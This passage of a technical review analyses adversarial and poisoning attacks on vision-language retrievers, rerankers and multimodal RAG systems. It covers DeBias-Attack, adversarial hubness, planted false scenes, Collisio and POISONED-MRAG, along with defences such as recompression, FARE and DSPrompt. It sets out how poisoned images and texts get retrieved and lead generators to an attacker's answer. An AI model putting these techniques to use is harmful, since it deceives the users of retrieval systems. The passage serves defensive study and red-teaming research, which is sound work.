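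They attribute this to the surrogate's gradient, which reflects the model's own peculiarities as well as the photograph's content. They call this dependence on the model surrogate-specific bias. To test for it, they computed perturbations on CLIP-ViT from three starting points: the real photograph, random noise, and the average of all photographs in the dataset, which shows nothing recognizable. They added each perturbation to the real photograph. All three kinds worked on CLIP-ViT. On ALBEF and TCL, the perturbations computed from noise or the average image lost more of their effect than those computed from the photograph, but they held up better on CLIP-CNN. A perturbation unrelated to the picture can therefore succeed, but its effect transfers mainly to related models.

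Their method, DeBias-Attack, estimates the bias and removes most of it. It runs one optimization on the photograph and a second on the average image with a little fresh noise. The first supplies the main gradient g. The second supplies a reference gradient r, which stands for the surrogate's own preferences. The method then subtracts the part of g that points along r:

g′ = g − β · (max(⟨g, r⟩, 0) / ‖r‖²) · r

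β sets the strength of the correction, from no change at β = 0 to complete removal of the shared component at β = 1. After each step, the method also chooses a replacement for one word of the caption.

The correction helps when the target model differs from the surrogate. With ALBEF as the surrogate, on Flickr30k, raising β from 0 to 0.9 increased text-retrieval success from 56.9% to 70.1% on CLIP-ViT and from 59.3% to 70.9% on CLIP-CNN. On TCL, success fell slightly, from 93.3% to 91.9%. This is consistent with the paper's analysis, in which, to a first approximation, removing r strengthens the attack on another model only if moving along r would have weakened it there. TCL resembles ALBEF, so it probably shares some of ALBEF's preferences, and removing them weakens the attack.

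### Transfer between the four models

These are the success rates of DeBias-Attack at k = 1, in per cent, with a pixel budget of 8/255 and one replaced word. Each cell gives text retrieval first and image retrieval second.

| Dataset and surrogate | ALBEF | TCL | CLIP-ViT | CLIP-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO, ALBEF | 100 / 100 | 95.2 / 94.9 | 83.9 / 86.3 | 82.4 / 86.1 |
| MSCOCO, TCL | 95.5 / 96.1 | 100 / 100 | 82.9 / 85.5 | 83.9 / 86.5 |
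| MSCOCO, CLIP-ViT | 75.8 / 77.3 | 76.4 / 77.0 | 100 / 100 | 89.8 / 91.7 |
| MSCOCO, CLIP-CNN | 66.7 / 69.9 | 69.2 / 71.5 | 85.2 / 87.8 | 100 / 100 |
| Flickr30k, ALBEF | 100 / 100 | 97.7 / 97.3 | 70.1 / 73.3 | 70.9 / 75.0 |
| Flickr30k, TCL | 93.4 / 94.6 | 100 / 100 | 68.1 / 72.7 | 69.4 / 76.5 |
| Flickr30k, CLIP-ViT | 61.5 / 67.2 | 65.0 / 70.0 | 100 / 100 | 83.0 / 84.1 |
| Flickr30k, CLIP-CNN | 50.2 / 59.4 | 59.1 / 64.6 | 70.9 / 75.5 | 100 / 100 |

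On MSCOCO, ALBEF and TCL are the only single surrogates that exceed 80% on every other model, and no single surrogate does so on Flickr30k. There, ALBEF and TCL reach 68% to 77% on the CLIP models, and the lowest rate in the table, from CLIP-CNN to ALBEF, is about 50%. MSCOCO's larger test set may explain part of the difference, since among 5,000 photographs more will score close to the correct match and can outrank it.

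One DeBias-Attack result is doubtful. For text retrieval from ALBEF to TCL on Flickr30k, the main table lists 97.7%, but the ablation tables list 91.9% for what appear to be the same settings. The CLIP figures agree between the tables. The lower value would put DeBias-Attack behind two of its competitors on that pair, but not on the CLIP models.

### The contribution of the caption

In image retrieval the caption is the search query, so replacing a word in it changes the user's query. An attacker who can only plant images in the collection cannot do this.

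In two studies, changing one word of the caption succeeded more often than perturbing the photograph. On MSCOCO, with ALBEF as the surrogate and CLIP-ViT as the target, Yu and colleagues measured image-retrieval success of 27.3% for a basic attack on the photograph alone, 52.0% for changing one word alone, and 86.3% for DeBias-Attack, which changes both. Ren and colleagues found the same order on Flickr30k with a smaller pixel budget of 2/255, where success was 13.1% for the photograph alone, 43.2% for the word alone, and 60.2% for their combined attack, SimVLA. They point out that earlier work limits how many words an attack may replace but not what the replacements may mean. A new word can therefore change what the caption describes, in which case every competent model will rank the photograph lower.

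These figures do not show exactly how much the image and text changes each contribute, because the image-only attack is old and simple. In the modality ablation by Yu and colleagues, removing the image perturbation reduced attack success more than removing the word change when the target was ALBEF or TCL, and the gap was narrower on the CLIP models. Still, the image-only rates are the ones that matter for a poisoned collection, and they are well below 80%.

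### Descriptions by Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o

Yu and colleagues also gave closed models the perturbed photographs they had made using ALBEF and asked for a description within 50 words. They used CLIP to score how well each image and description matched, and counted an attack as successful if the score was below the average for unperturbed photographs. The success rate was 67.7% on Claude 3.5 and 67.5% on GPT-4o. An earlier attack by Jia, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic-Aligned Adversarial Evolution Triangle for High-Transferability Vision-Language Attack*, reached 52.7% on Claude 3.5 and 58.7% on GPT-4o.

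The success rate for unperturbed photographs is missing. About half of any roughly symmetric set of scores lies below the average, so these photographs would probably "succeed" about 50% of the time. On that assumption, DeBias-Attack adds perhaps 17 percentage points on these two models, and the earlier attack adds almost nothing on Claude 3.5. The result for BLIP-2, an open model, fits the rule badly because only 10.5% of its descriptions counted as successes. That would mean the attack improved most of them, unless the threshold for that model worked differently.

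Yu and colleagues also average the success rate over thresholds from 0.20 to 0.40, as evidence that the advantage does not depend on one threshold, but this average is nearly a restatement of the mean score. For Claude 3.5 the mean score is 0.2981, and (0.40 − 0.2981) / 0.20 gives 50.95%, exactly the reported value. The direct comparison is more informative. On Claude 3.5, DeBias-Attack produced the lower score for 322 photographs and the earlier attack for 158. DeBias-Attack is therefore the stronger of the two, but these counts do not measure how much damage either attack does.

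Ren and colleagues asked two newer closed models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, whether a photograph and its caption match. SimVLA succeeded on 56.4% of 1,000 pairs against GPT-5.4 and 45.2% against GPT-5.5. But its captions contain a replaced word, so a model that reports a mismatch may be right.

### Losing first place and gaining it

Suppose a user searches for "a dog catching a frisbee" in a collection of five pictures. The scores below are invented, and they stand for the output of a model the attacker has never seen. The attacker tries two separate attacks, one on the correct photograph and one on an advertisement they want to promote.

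| Picture | Score before | Score after its perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Dog catching a frisbee (correct match) | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Dog running | 0.29 | unchanged |
| People playing frisbee | 0.27 | unchanged |
| Cat on a lawn | 0.22 | unchanged |
| Shoe advertisement (attacker's picture) | 0.05 | 0.12 |

The first attack lowers the correct photograph's score by 0.03, which puts the running dog first, and a benchmark counts the attack as a success. The second attack raises the advertisement's score by 0.07, but the advertisement still ranks last and would have to gain more than 0.26 to rank first. Adding photographs to the collection makes the first attack easier because more of them will score just below the correct one. It makes the second attack harder because one of them may score above the correct one, which would raise the score the advertisement has to beat.

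Breaking a match transfers much more easily than promoting an image because of the geometry of the vectors. For a given query, the image vectors that would rank first form a small region around the query vector. An attack that promotes an image must move its vector into that region, while one that breaks a match can move the vector in nearly any direction to get it out. If vectors were spread evenly over all directions in 512 dimensions, fewer than one in a billion would have a cosine above 0.3 with a given query. Real embeddings are not spread evenly, but a perturbation that partly fails on a new model can still push an image out of the region, whereas it has little chance of moving an unrelated one in.

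Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, tested promotion on MSCOCO's 5,000 photographs. They perturbed one picture, with a budget of 16/255, to move its vector towards the average vector of 100 captions, and then searched with all 25,000 captions. On ImageBind, an open embedding model, such a picture has an average similarity of 0.392 with the captions, while genuine photographs average 0.311 with their own captions. The perturbed picture therefore ranks first in most searches on the model it was built for. For the transfer test, they built the picture on three of four models and tested it on the fourth.

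| Target model | First place, built on the target | First place, built on the other three | Top ten, built on the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 85.1% | 76.9% | 98.2% |
| OpenCLIP-ViT | 84.4% | 76.2% | 98.1% |
| OpenCLIP-RN50 | 97.6% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| AudioCLIP | 62.0% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

The figures in the first two rows are high because ImageBind keeps the core image encoder of OpenCLIP-ViT, so each model was in effect a surrogate for the other. In the last two rows, the poisoned image does slightly better than a random image, which would rank first for 0.02% of queries. Zhang, Suya and colleagues explain that on these models the poisoned image moves towards the average caption, but not far enough to become the nearest neighbour of many individual captions.

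OpenCLIP-RN50 has a convolutional image encoder, like CLIP-CNN, and the ensemble that failed on it included a transformer CLIP. Between those two kinds of CLIP, DeBias-Attack broke about 90% of matches on MSCOCO, and even the basic attack on the photograph alone broke 22% to 30%. But promotion succeeded in 0.1% of searches. The near-zero rates for the perturbed page should therefore be compared with the promotion result, since that page also had to outrank every genuine competitor.

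### What the owner of a retrieval system can learn

In the benchmarks, both kinds of attack transfer best to close relatives of the surrogate, so a private variant of a public encoder gives limited protection. Zhang, Suya and colleagues tested such a transfer on an image search application from the vector database company Pinecone, which runs a proprietary version of CLIP. In a gallery of only 200 bird photographs, the attacker's image, made using OpenCLIP-ViT as the surrogate, ranked first for 7.5% of queries and in the top five for 31.7%.

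These benchmarks also indicate how easily someone who can alter genuine images could hide them. The headline figures overstate the danger to a system that passes several images to its generator, because the attacks push fewer matches out of the top five or ten than out of first place. *Boosting Transferability in Vision-Language Attacks via Diversification along the Intersection Region* (Gao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) reports that one early attack, built on ALBEF and tested on CLIP-ViT, pushed 34.1% of matches out of first place in text retrieval, 14.1% out of the top five and 8.5% out of the top ten. SimVLA is stronger, but its rate in image retrieval between the same models also drops, from 60.2% at k = 1 to 33.3% at k = 10. When the basic attack perturbed the photograph alone, only 2.9% of matches left the top ten.

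Ren and colleagues found that JPEG compression changed SimVLA's success on CLIP-ViT by less than three points. Recompressing uploads could still help against perturbed images, because much of SimVLA's effect on that model may come from the replaced word, which compression does not change.

The benchmarks provide almost no evidence about planted images, because their success rates do not measure whether the retriever returned an image the attacker chose. The four standard models are also general photograph and caption models. The owner of a system that searches scanned pages with a model like ColPali therefore cannot use these tables to judge whether the risk is high or low.

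## On-topic poisoned images across related retrievers and rerankers

The perturbed document page and the advertisement-like pictures of the hubness experiments had no visible connection to the searches they targeted, so only their pixel patterns could get them retrieved. An attacker can instead start with a picture that is already about the question. In a study presented at the computational linguistics conference ACL in July 2026, Ha and colleagues plant such pictures and test them on retrievers and rerankers that were not used to make them.

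### The false scene and the perturbation on CLIP

The questions come from MultimodalQA and WebQA, two public benchmarks whose answers often depend on an image. Each planted item pairs a false caption with a generated image that matches it. CLIP, the retriever, evidently ranks items by image alone, since it never returned the blank or irrelevant images that carried a false caption. The caption matters only after retrieval, when the generator, and in some setups the reranker, receives it with the image.

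Planting the scene as drawn requires no access to the system's models, and the perturbed version requires only CLIP's weights. These are the results on MultimodalQA with CLIP as the retriever and no reranker:

| Planted image | Retrieved | Attacker's answer given |
|---|---|---|
| False scene | 36.0% | 22.4% |
| False scene, perturbed against CLIP | 88.8% | 56.8% |

Every percentage here is a multiple of 0.8, which is consistent with a total of 125 questions. If there were 125, the perturbation raised the number of questions for which CLIP returned the planted picture from 45 to 111, and the number of false answers from 28 to 71.

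The abstract by Ha and colleagues reports a success rate of up to 56% "even under restricted access". That figure matches the result for the perturbed image, which is made with access to CLIP's weights, so the restriction seems to apply to the rest of the system. An attacker without any model reached 22.4%. An attacker who knows that the system uses a CLIP-type retriever, but not which one, would probably achieve a rate between these two, with the exact rate depending on how much of the perturbation's effect survives the change of retriever.

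With the perturbed picture, the generator still answered about 11% of the questions correctly and gave a wrong answer other than the attacker's for roughly a third. An unattacked system would have got some of those wrong too.

The perturbation does not seem to make the scene less effective at misleading the generator. The ratio of false answers to retrieved pictures is 62% for the unperturbed scene and 64% for the perturbed one. Some of these answers may be guesses, because the generator gave the attacker's answer for 4.8% to 9.6% of questions even when the planted picture was useless. Correcting for guesses at that rate lowers the ratio to between 45% and 54% for the unperturbed scene and about 63% for the perturbed one. The perturbation may therefore also make the scene slightly better at misleading the generator, but a sample of 45 retrieved pictures is too small to tell.

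### OpenCLIP and SigLIP

Ha and colleagues then test the images built on CLIP, unchanged, on OpenCLIP and SigLIP. Both are closely related to CLIP, since all three models encode images and texts separately and learned from images and captions collected on the web. OpenCLIP repeats CLIP's training recipe on public data. SigLIP, from Google, uses a different training loss, which judges each image-text pair separately instead of comparing it with all the others in the batch. A system that retrieves document pages with GME or ColPali is much further from CLIP, so success on OpenCLIP and SigLIP would be little evidence that the images also work there.

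According to the abstract, the targeted attack "transfers effectively across four different retrievers without re-optimizing the adversaries". If the four include CLIP, on which success is not transfer, only three are new retrievers, including OpenCLIP and SigLIP.

The claim concerns the planted picture as a whole, so it does not separate the effect of the perturbation from that of the scene. Separating them would require the unperturbed picture's rate on each new retriever, because another retriever may rank the scene higher or lower than CLIP does.

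Even with that control, the result depends on the starting picture. In an invented example, an attacker targets ten questions on a retriever they have never seen. Before perturbation, the planted scene outscores the best genuine image for three questions and falls short for the other seven by 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.11. If the perturbation raises the score by 0.12 on the surrogate but by only 0.03 on this retriever, the planted scene ranks first for six questions at k = 1. An irrelevant page that starts 0.20 short for every question would also gain 0.03 from the same perturbation, but it would rank first for none.

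In both cases, a quarter of the perturbation's effect carried over to the new retriever. Yet an experimenter who used only the on-topic scene would report that the attack transfers, unlike one who used only the irrelevant page. This may largely explain why Ha and colleagues and Shereen and colleagues reach opposite conclusions. Even if their perturbations carried over equally badly, the on-topic pictures would do far better because many already rank near the top.

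The hubness experiments, which started from unrelated pictures, suggest that little of a perturbation's effect carries over to another model unless the two models are nearly the same. With on-topic pictures, the scene probably accounts for most of the transfer, while the perturbation probably decides the close cases. MultimodalQA has too few questions here to measure a small contribution. For two independent rates near 50%, each from 125 questions, the difference has a standard error of about 6 points. Comparing the two versions question by question would reduce this error, but not enough to distinguish a gain of two or three points from chance.

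Ha and colleagues also present a universal attack, the globalized poisoning attack. It reduced the generator's accuracy to 0% on the models it was built for, but its universal image transferred to other retrievers less well than the targeted images did. The margins in the example explain why, since a universal image has no on-topic scene to bring it near the top of the ranking.

### A reranker that looks for "Yes"

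The reranker in these experiments is the vision-language model that judges whether each of the retriever's five candidates is relevant to the question. Before such a model writes a reply, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the score is the probability of one particular reply:

r(q, x) = P("Yes" | prompt, question q, candidate x)

The system keeps the candidate or candidates with the highest r. Depending on the configuration, x is either the image alone or the image with its caption.

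A poisoned image now only has to reach fifth place, because the retriever's score no longer matters once the list of five exists. But the image must also score as relevant under a model that the attacker did not optimize against.

On MultimodalQA, the perturbed image was retrieved for 88.8% of the 125 questions (111) without a reranker, 60.8% (76) with image-only reranking, and 74.4% (93) when the reranker also used captions. The retriever placed the image among its five candidates for at least 111 questions, so the image-only reranker kept at most about 68% of the perturbed images it received, and the reranker that also used captions kept at most about 84%.

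This is a strict test of transfer to an unseen component, and the attack passed it for most questions, most likely because of the visible scene. The reranker is asked about relevance, not truth, and a false scene about the right subject is relevant. The judges in Shereen and colleagues' experiments saw an irrelevant page instead, and the stricter judge rejected it every time in the ordinary attack. A reranker is also weaker than a judge by design, because it compares candidates and always keeps one. If the genuine images are poor, it selects a mediocre planted one.

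The perturbation could still have contributed. LLaVA, the open model used as the reranker in some of these tests, uses an image encoder taken from CLIP, so a perturbation computed to move an image towards a question in CLIP's space might also push LLaVA towards "Yes". A control could put the perturbed and unperturbed versions of each scene into the same list of five and compare how often the reranker keeps each one. Comparing only the final rates would not isolate the effect on the reranker, because the perturbed version reaches it more often.

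Showing the reranker captions as well as pictures helped the attacker. Genuine captions do help a reranker recognize genuine pictures, but the attacker writes the planted caption with the question in mind, while genuine captions were not written to answer a particular question. Adding captions gave the attacker a net gain of 17 questions out of 125, more than chance would readily produce. If this result holds for other collections, an operator who uses such a reranker on outside content would do better to show it only the pictures. This protection is partial, since the image-only reranker still passed on the planted picture for three in five questions.

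### One image against LLaVA and Qwen together

The strongest form of universal attack optimizes a single image to look relevant to the CLIP retriever for every question, raise the reranker's probability of "Yes", and make the generator's answer useless. Ha and colleagues also tested this attack on models from different families, with LLaVA as the reranker and a model from Alibaba's Qwen series as the generator. The attack barely lowered recall in that setting, so the genuine images still reached the generator nearly as often as before.

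This result measures how hard it is to find one set of pixel changes that works on several dissimilar models. It is not evidence that the attack fails to transfer from LLaVA to Qwen, because the joint attack assumes access to all the models and includes them in its objective. Shereen and colleagues had the same difficulty when they built one universal page for several retrievers.

The result is still encouraging for defenders. If an attacker with all the weights struggles against a mixed system, one who has to guess the models should struggle more. But this reasoning applies only to the universal attack. The targeted images never needed gradients from the reranker or the generator, so mixing model families does not remove what makes them work. All the generators in the study are open models, so it does not show how closed ones respond to false images and captions.

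### A cross-encoder in place of the cosine

Another common kind of reranker is the cross-encoder, a model trained to take a text and an image together and output a single matching score. Lazzaro, Mura and colleagues tested one in *Poison once, fool many* (*Knowledge-Based Systems*, 2026). Their attack, Collisio, targets a search engine that returns photographs for a written query and has no generator.

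This test separates the effect of the perturbation from that of the visible content more cleanly than MultimodalQA does. The attacker picks a random photograph from the collection, excluding the correct one, and perturbs it so that its vector moves towards that of a target caption. The attacker then adds this one photograph to the collection, which holds 1,000 pictures for Flickr30k and 5,000 for MSCOCO. The experimenters repeat this for 500 target captions. They search with either the target caption or the correct photograph's other captions (about 2,000 searches), which the attacker has not seen. An unperturbed random photograph would reach the top five in about 0.5% of searches on Flickr30k and 0.1% on MSCOCO, so nearly all of any success comes from the perturbation.

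The model is BLIP-2, an open vision-language model that can score a match in two ways. Lazzaro and colleagues always build the image against BLIP-2's cosine score. They then rank the collection either by that score or by the model's image-text matching score (ITM), the output of its cross-encoder. These are the percentages of searches in which the planted image reached first place or the top five, with a budget of 8/255:

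| Collection and search text | First place, cosine | First place, ITM | Top five, cosine | Top five, ITM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr30k, target caption | 99.0 | 53.8 | 100.0 | 99.0 |
| Flickr30k, other captions | 49.0 | 6.9 | 88.4 | 81.7 |
| MSCOCO, target caption | 90.8 | 40.4 | 98.2 | 81.0 |
| MSCOCO, other captions | 33.7 | 4.1 | 62.8 | 47.7 |

The change of score lowers the attacker's first-place rate far more than the top-five rate. With other captions on Flickr30k, the first-place rate falls to about a seventh of what it was, while the top-five rate stays above nine tenths of what it was. The make-up of the collection probably explains the difference. For a typical caption, one of the thousand photographs really matches, and ITM ranks it first 90% of the time without an attack. The next four places go to photographs that only share a subject or setting with the caption. The planted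 image apparently gets a higher ITM score than those but a lower one than the true match. MSCOCO has five times as many photographs and so more near-matches, which would explain the lower top-five rates there.

A system would therefore gain a lot from a cross-encoder that the attacker has not prepared for if it passes only the top image to its generator, but little if it passes five. Lazzaro and colleagues similarly found that, on CLIP, planting five or ten images pushed the correct image out of the top five and top ten more often, because the planted images took up the places. A reranker cannot bring back a genuine image that planted ones have crowded out of its list.

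How BLIP-2 computes the two scores offers a reason why the attack loses so much. The model summarizes each picture in 32 vectors z₁ to z₃₂. For the cosine score it compares each of them with the text vector t and keeps the best match. For ITM it recomputes the 32 vectors with the words of the query in view, applies the same linear classifier w to each, and averages the results:

s_cos(q, x) = maxᵢ cos(zᵢ(x), t(q))

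s_ITM(q, x) = (1/32) Σᵢ w · zᵢ(x, q)

An attacker who optimizes the cosine score needs only one of the 32 vectors to match the caption. The second formula averages the vectors, giving each a weight of 1/32, so a perturbation that changes only that one should do much worse. This explanation fits the results of Lazzaro and colleagues, but they do not test it. Their results would also fit the simpler explanation that a model processing the text and image together can detect a mismatch between them.

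The two scores also share an image encoder and most of their other weights, so whatever the perturbation does to BLIP-2's basic picture features also affects the cross-encoder. The experiment changes only how the system scores a match, which makes it a mild test of transfer. A reranker with its own image encoder, trained by someone else, would presumably resist the attack better than these figures indicate. The table covers an attacker who optimized for the wrong score, but the ITM weights are as public as the rest of BLIP-2, so an attacker who expected the cross-encoder could optimize against it directly.

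Lazzaro and colleagues conclude that a larger perturbation budget helps much less when the attacker does not know the scoring method, which is true in percentage points but not in proportion. For other captions on Flickr30k, doubling the budget from 4/255 to 8/255 raised the first-place rate from 31.0% to 49.0% under cosine and from 4.7% to 6.9% under ITM. These are similar proportional gains, a factor of 1.6 under cosine and 1.5 under ITM. On MSCOCO the factor was slightly larger under ITM (1.9) than under cosine (1.7). The extra budget transferred about as well as the original budget did, but it added few percentage points under ITM because the first-place rate there started so low.

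### Better attacks on the surrogate, no better on the reranker

Collisio's main idea is to optimize the image against several phrasings of the query at once, much as an ensemble attack optimizes against several models. The attacker collects variants of the target caption by swapping in synonyms, asking a language model for paraphrases, or captioning the pictures that the search engine already returns for the query.

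The method works against the cosine score. With a budget of 8/255, the best variant raised the first-place rate on BLIP-2 for other captions from 49.0% to 61.0% on Flickr30k and from 33.7% to 43.0% on MSCOCO. Under ITM, the best gains were from 6.9% to 8.5% on Flickr30k and from 4.1% to 4.6% on MSCOCO, and some variants that helped on the surrogate lowered the rate. For example, using five captions drawn from the five top-ranked pictures raised the Flickr30k rate from 49.0% to 57.3% under cosine but lowered it from 6.9% to 6.0% under ITM. The top-five rate on Flickr30k improved under both scores, from 88.4% to 93.8% under cosine and from 81.7% to 87.2% under ITM.

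An attacker who could measure progress only on the surrogate would have counted that variant as an improvement. The differences under ITM are small, and most first-place rates are too close to zero to rank the variants reliably. Still, a twelve-point gain on the surrogate corresponded to a gain of less than two points on the cross-encoder, so surrogate results are a poor guide to what a reranked system will return.

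The study also shows how much the choice of retriever matters, even without a reranker. On Flickr30k, with the smaller budget of 4/255, poisoned images built on CLIP with a transformer image encoder ranked first for 100% of target captions and 89.2% of other captions. The rates for BLIP-2 were 85.2% and 31.0%. CLIP is again easier to attack, as the modality gap would suggest. BLIP-2 also retrieves better, ranking the right photograph first for 85.1% of captions, compared with 61.2% for CLIP. Poisoned images disrupt unrelated searches more on CLIP. Adding one to Flickr30k lowered the share of these searches that ranked the right photograph first by 2.8 points for the transformer version of CLIP and 4.2 points for the convolutional version, compared with 0.1 points for BLIP-2.

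On Flickr30k, an unrelated photograph with a perturbation ranked first under ITM in 53.8% of searches that used the exact target caption, but in only 6.9% when the user worded the search differently. On-topic scenes reached 60.8% on MultimodalQA with the image-only reranker. The 53.8% and 60.8% figures come from different collections and different rerankers, so their closeness may be accidental. Rewording should hurt the on-topic scenes much less, because a false scene about a rooster is still about a rooster however the user phrases the question. Testing this would require running reworded MultimodalQA questions through the reranker.

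### Compression and hardened encoders

An operator can also recompress every image in the collection as a JPEG before encoding it, a change that an attacker working on the uncompressed pipeline would not have allowed for. Lazzaro and colleagues tried this at quality levels 99, 94 and 89, using poisoned images built on the transformer version of CLIP.

Compression at level 99 substantially reduced the attack's success at a budget of 4/255 but helped less as the budget grew. Levels 94 and 89 remained effective at higher budgets, and at 24/255 the attack had its lowest success rate against level 89 of all the defences. Compression affected ordinary retrieval only modestly. On Flickr30k, the right photograph came first for 61.2% of captions without compression, 61.7% at level 94 and 58.0% at level 89. Compression was much less effective against the attack of Ren and colleagues, which also replaced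 a word of the caption, than against Collisio, which relies on the pixels alone. Lazzaro and colleagues note that an attacker who knew about the compression step could include it in the optimization.

The other defence replaces CLIP with FARE, a version of CLIP that its developers fine-tuned on perturbed images so that small pixel changes move its vectors less. Here the attacker builds the images on the hardened model itself, so the test measures resistance under full access, not transfer. The more strongly hardened of two FARE models kept the first-place rate below 20% on both collections up to a budget of 16/255, although at that budget the planted image reached the top five in more than 40% of searches on Flickr30k. At 16/255 and above, the perturbations on the FARE models also became recognizable and concentrated on the people in the picture. In one example, a child's face came to resemble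 an adult's. To move a hardened encoder, the attacker has to change what the picture shows, and such a change is more likely to work on other models.

Neither defence works against an image that showed the false answer from the start. Recompressing Ha and colleagues' drawn scenes would leave them just as relevant to their questions, and CLIP retrieved them for 36% of the questions even though they contained no perturbation.

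## Image-text pairs in which the text carries the false answer

In the MultimodalQA experiments, Ha and colleagues planted a false picture together with a false caption, so either could have misled the generator. The roles are more clearly separated in Liu and colleagues' *POISONED-MRAG* (titled *MRAG-Corrupter* in 2026), where the picture and a copy of the user's question get the planted item retrieved and a written passage supplies the false answer. They test eight generators, most of them closed.

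### The planted pair

The user submits a photograph and a question about it, such as a picture of a bridge and the question of who designed it, and the system passes the three best-matching image-text pairs to the generator. Liu and colleagues use two collections: InfoSeek, whose 481,782 pairs accompany questions that require knowledge about the thing in the picture, and OVEN, whose 335,135 pairs come from a benchmark for recognizing Wikipedia entities in photographs. They choose 50 queries from each collection and plant five pairs for each query, about one for every 96,000 pairs stored in InfoSeek.

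Because the system passes on only three items, five well-placed pairs can exclude all genuine evidence. The main comparison in *ToxicRAG* (2026), a study of text collections, makes the attacker's task harder by allowing each method only one planted document per question.

The text of each planted pair begins with the user's question, word for word, to get the pair retrieved, and continues with a description that leads the generator to the attacker's answer. This construction comes from PoisonedRAG and is still common in work on text-only systems. *Architecture Matters* (2026), a comparison of text RAG systems, plants a passage of this kind in one condition and a plain false statement of the same wrong answer in another. The plain statement controls for the repeated question, much as an unperturbed picture controls for the perturbation.

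Liu and colleagues test two versions of the picture. In the matching version ("clean-label"), the picture fits the false description, and a perturbation computed with the retriever's weights brings its vector closer to the user's query. In the copied version ("dirty-label"), the picture is the same photograph the user submits, paired with a false description. The attacker needs no model for the copied version but must have the photograph, which is plausible when users submit well-known pictures from the web and unlikely when they take their own. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that most attacks on multimodal RAG make some assumption of this kind.

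### How the picture and the question add up

A common way to compare a query with a stored pair is to add the picture vector and the text vector on each side and take the cosine of the two sums. Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *DSPrompt*, a study of a defence against poisoning, use this score:

score = ((p + t) · (a + b)) / (‖p + t‖ ‖a + b‖)

Here p and t are the vectors of the user's picture and question, and a and b are those of the stored picture and text. Expanding the numerator gives the products p·a, t·b, p·b and t·a. Copying the user's photograph raises p·a to 1, the highest possible value. Repeating the question raises t·b, but not to 1, because the false description after it also affects b.

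The next table uses invented values. The products p·b and t·a add up to 0.45 in every row, and the denominator is 2.5.

| Stored pair | p·a | t·b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Planted, no perturbation, no question | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Planted, question only | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Planted, perturbation only | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Planted, both | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

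With either change alone, the planted pair is just behind the genuine one, and with both it is well ahead. Measured retrieval for the matching version on InfoSeek follows the same pattern, rising from 0.31 with the question alone to 0.97 with both changes.

Text that sounds like the query could make up for a perturbation that transfers badly, much as an on-topic scene could. In the example, the planted pair with the question overtakes the genuine pair once p·a rises from 0.35 to just above 0.40. The perturbation raised p·a by 0.45 on the surrogate, so only about a ninth of that effect would need to carry over to another retriever.

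Without its perturbation, the attack could also succeed a good deal more often than the fall in retrieval to 0.31 suggests. That figure is the share of planted items among the three retrieved, which averages 0.93 planted items per query, so anywhere from 31% to 93% of queries could have retrieved at least one. A single planted item can be enough, as the 54% success rate after the removal of duplicate images showed.

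### What changed the generators' answers

With matching pairs, the generators gave the attacker's answer after real retrieval for an average of 90% of queries on InfoSeek and 86% on OVEN. With the copied picture, the averages were 98% and 94%. The eight generators answered the same 50 queries on each collection, so averaging over generators does not remove the uncertainty from having so few queries.

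The copied, unperturbed picture did better than the perturbed one, so the generators did not need a pixel pattern to give wrong answers. The planted text is ordinary prose that any competent language model can read, and it was written without gradients from a closed generator. The high rates on closed models show that these models answer from false text placed in their context, not that a perturbation transfers to them.

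Retrieval alone does not fully explain the difference between the two versions. On InfoSeek, both have retrieval figures near 1, but their success rates differ by eight points. Perhaps the generator is more likely to accept a false description when it appears with the exact photograph the user submitted. In the matching version, the evidence contains a different picture, so the generator may be less likely to apply the description to the user's subject.

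The conditions favoured the attacker, because when all three retrieved items are planted, the generator receives three descriptions that agree and no genuine one. The 54% result, with one planted item among three, is probably a better guide to a collection where the attacker manages to place only one item.

As a baseline, Liu and colleagues planted images that contained the instruction themselves, and the success rate was 0.00. The retriever never returned these images, so the result doesn't show whether generators would ignore such instructions. In experiments by Shereen and colleagues, images containing readable text did mislead small open generators once the retriever had returned them.

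Liu, Lai and colleagues later tested the matching version in a way that isolates the text more completely. They ran the attack on InfoSeek with an open retriever, OpenCLIP, and open generators. The system gives the generator the user's picture and question but only the captions of the retrieved items, so the planted pictures never reach it. Without a defence, the retriever ranked a planted item first for every query, and the generator gave the attacker's answer for 60% of queries. The planted text alone therefore caused all of these false answers, except any the generator gave by chance.

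The rate is well below the 90% in the original study. Different generators may explain the gap, and so may the system's 300-character limit on captions. The planted text begins by repeating the question, so a long question could push part of the false description past the limit. The prompt also lets the generator reply that the context is insufficient, but it helps the attacker by telling the generator to rely on the retrieved text and not on outside knowledge.

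### Three retrievers, but probably no transfer

The retrieval figures of 0.97, 0.90 and 0.80 for the matching version come from CLIP-SF, a version of CLIP that combines picture and text scores, and from ViT-B-32 and ViT-H-14, which are named after a small and a large image encoder. Liu and colleagues probably rebuilt the images for each retriever, in which case the figures do not measure transfer. They explain the lower figures by saying that the best attack settings differ between retrievers, which would make little sense if they had reused finished images.

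Even with fixed images, the comparison would not have shown how much of the 0.80 comes from the pixels, because it has no unperturbed control on ViT-B-32 or ViT-H-14. The repeated question alone reaches 0.31 on CLIP-SF, but it could score higher or lower on those two models.

The near-perfect retrieval of the copied version on all three does not depend on the model. Any encoder gives two identical pictures identical vectors, so p·a is 1 whatever the weights are. An operator who replaces the retriever with a private one therefore gains no protection against this version.

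### Defences that act on the pixels

Liu and colleagues tried several defences and judged all of them limited. One defence, purification, processes each image to remove small adversarial changes before the retriever encodes it. It sharply reduced the success of the matching version but had little effect on the copied version, which has no perturbation to remove. This agrees with the ablation, in which the matching version lost most of its advantage in retrieval without the perturbation.

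*DSPrompt* defends by changing the retriever instead. Liu, Lai and colleagues insert a few learned vectors ("soft prompts") into each layer of the encoder and keep its other weights fixed. They train these vectors on freshly perturbed pairs so that planted items rank low and genuine ones keep their rank. The vectors make up less than 1% of the parameters. On the matching version of the attack, which they did not use in training, the share of queries with a planted item in the top three fell from 100% to 18%, and the attacker's success rate from 60% to 12%.

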